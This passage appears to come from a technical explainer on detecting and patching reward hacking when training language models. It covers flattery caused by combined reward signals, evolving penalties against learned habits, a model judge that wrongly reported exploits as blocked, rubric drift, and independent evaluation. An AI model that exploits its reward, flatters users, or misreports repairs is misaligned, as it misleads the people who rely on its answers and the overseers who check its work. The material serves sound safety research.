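According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. Such changes can still do harm together when the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and each of three new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.15. Adding any one signal leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.15, but adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.15, so only a test of the full combination would find the problem. The real update changed more than the reward, and OpenAI's account gives no reward weights.

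On the Sunday night after the release, the company made its first repair without further training. It edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery.

### Exploits that outlast a patch

A policy may keep using an exploit after engineers have corrected the reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* argues that a discovered exploit is permanent because the policy stores it in its weights. The researchers therefore attacked their own reward before training and found three exploits, including a fluent answer that earned full marks without any calculation.

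"Permanent" is too strong, judging by an experiment that patched the reward repeatedly during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling conversations and short stories. Their system, Dynalize, works alongside a frozen reward model:

1. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and proposes at most one new penalty.
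2. A judge model checks every new response against all the active penalties. Each match costs the response 0.5 points.
3. The system removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The system proposes penalties in the background and applies each updated list starting with the next batch of responses. The table uses outside benchmarks to compare this system with training on the reward model alone. "End" is the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

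| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, best | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose similarly until a penalty explicitly covered it. Several of the most common habits became much rarer after a penalty but persisted at a low rate until the end of training, while some less common ones disappeared within a few steps.

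The group baseline may be one reason to patch early. If all 16 responses in a group have the same bad habit, the penalty cancels out, as would any reward term they share. Assuming that responses are independent, this would happen in about 0.03% of groups when 60% of responses have the habit, and in 85% of groups when 99% do. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, so a penalty introduced that late would have had few stories without the word to reinforce.

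A habit can also spread to text that nobody scores. The reward model in the story task received only the finished story, but the share of the trained model's reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A team that checks only final answers could miss such changes.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model, supplementing the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the discovered habits. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy trained against the retrained model still exploited it, mostly in different ways. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) similarly finds that exploitation continues unless a patch repairs the reward function itself.

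Engineers also need to check that a patch works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) studied coding tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. A language model judged whether newly written tests would block these exploits. The researchers then ran the tests, which gave a clear answer in 61 of the cases where the model had said an exploit was blocked. The model was wrong in 30 of them. It also reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, when only one was. Engineers can check a repair by running both the exploit and a correct solution through the new reward, which must reject the exploit and accept the correct solution.

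### Rescoring a fixed set of outputs

Rescoring saved responses with every reward version can reveal unintended changes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a measure of drift for this purpose. For a rubric criterion c at training step t,

$$\text{Drift}(c,t)=1-\mathrm{corr}(s_t,s_0)$$

Here s₀ contains the original scores of the saved responses and sₜ their current scores. The correlation can be Spearman's, which compares rankings. Drift is 0 if the ranking is unchanged, about 1 if the old and new rankings are unrelated, and 2 if the ranking has reversed. When drift crosses a threshold the team has calibrated on its own data, people inspect the rubric or the system writes a new one.

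Suppose four saved responses originally scored 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Change to the reward | New scores | Drift | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| Add 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.12 |
| Double | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Swap the two best | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| Swap the two worst | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| Reverse the sign | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 2 | −2.5 | 1.12 |

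Drift stays at zero when the reward's scale or zero point changes, although either change can disrupt training. Also recording the rewards' mean and standard deviation before any normalisation would reveal both changes. Drift counts a swap of the two best responses the same as a swap of the two worst, although the best responses usually improve the policy more.

A single correlation over many prompts can raise false alarms. In the earlier two-prompt example, shifting each prompt's rewards by a different amount was harmless with a group baseline, but the correlation over all four answers falls to 0.45, which gives a drift of 0.55. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt gives the correct drift of zero.

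Some judges also give different scores to the same response. Teams can measure this noise by scoring the saved responses at least twice with the same judge version, then look for drift that exceeds it. If every saved response passes a yes-or-no criterion, the correlation is undefined, so the set needs both passes and failures.

Shan and Shao name three causes of drift: the policy writes new kinds of responses, it learns to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose, or the judge changes. If the responses are fixed, only a change in the judge can alter their scores, so with a frozen judge the measured drift stays at zero however badly the policy exploits it. Scoring a second set of recent responses with both the old and new versions would cover newer behaviour. Shan and Shao say that their measure still needs empirical validation, so teams have no published threshold for when to stop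 a run.

### Separate reward terms and independent tests

A total reward can hide opposite changes in its parts. If the average score for correctness falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the score for format rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the total stays at 0.8. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends tracking statistics for each term and checking whether the agent favours one that is easy to satisfy. It also advises engineers to watch the agent's behaviour, which can reveal exploits that don't show up in learning curves.

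*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports storing every prompt, all eight responses to it and each response's score on every reward term. An engineer who sees a suspicious average can then read the responses that produced it. Storing the reward version with these records would also show whether a jump in the average coincided with an edit to the reward.

Even complete logs record only what the reward measures. OpenAI Five's engineers therefore tracked the agent's skill by playing it against a fixed pool of opponents of known strength. They based its rating on who won, not on the training rewards, so they could compare ratings from before and after a reward change.

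A leftover from an early experiment with team spirit showed why this mattered. The engineers had drawn the value of team spirit at random for each game and given it to the policy as an input. They soon abandoned the idea, but surgery could not easily remove inputs, so 128 learned numbers stayed in the network. Someone later found that setting these numbers to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games, apparently against the unmodified version. The training reward was about the same either way, which may be why training had never made this improvement.

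An independent test also needs a different judge from the one used in training. In the Dynalize experiments, GLM 5.2, the language model that proposed the penalties, also graded the counselling benchmark, so the gains could have reflected its preferences. Baldo and colleagues repeated the grading with Kimi-K3, a model from another company. Training with penalties still scored higher at the end, 4.05 to 3.59.
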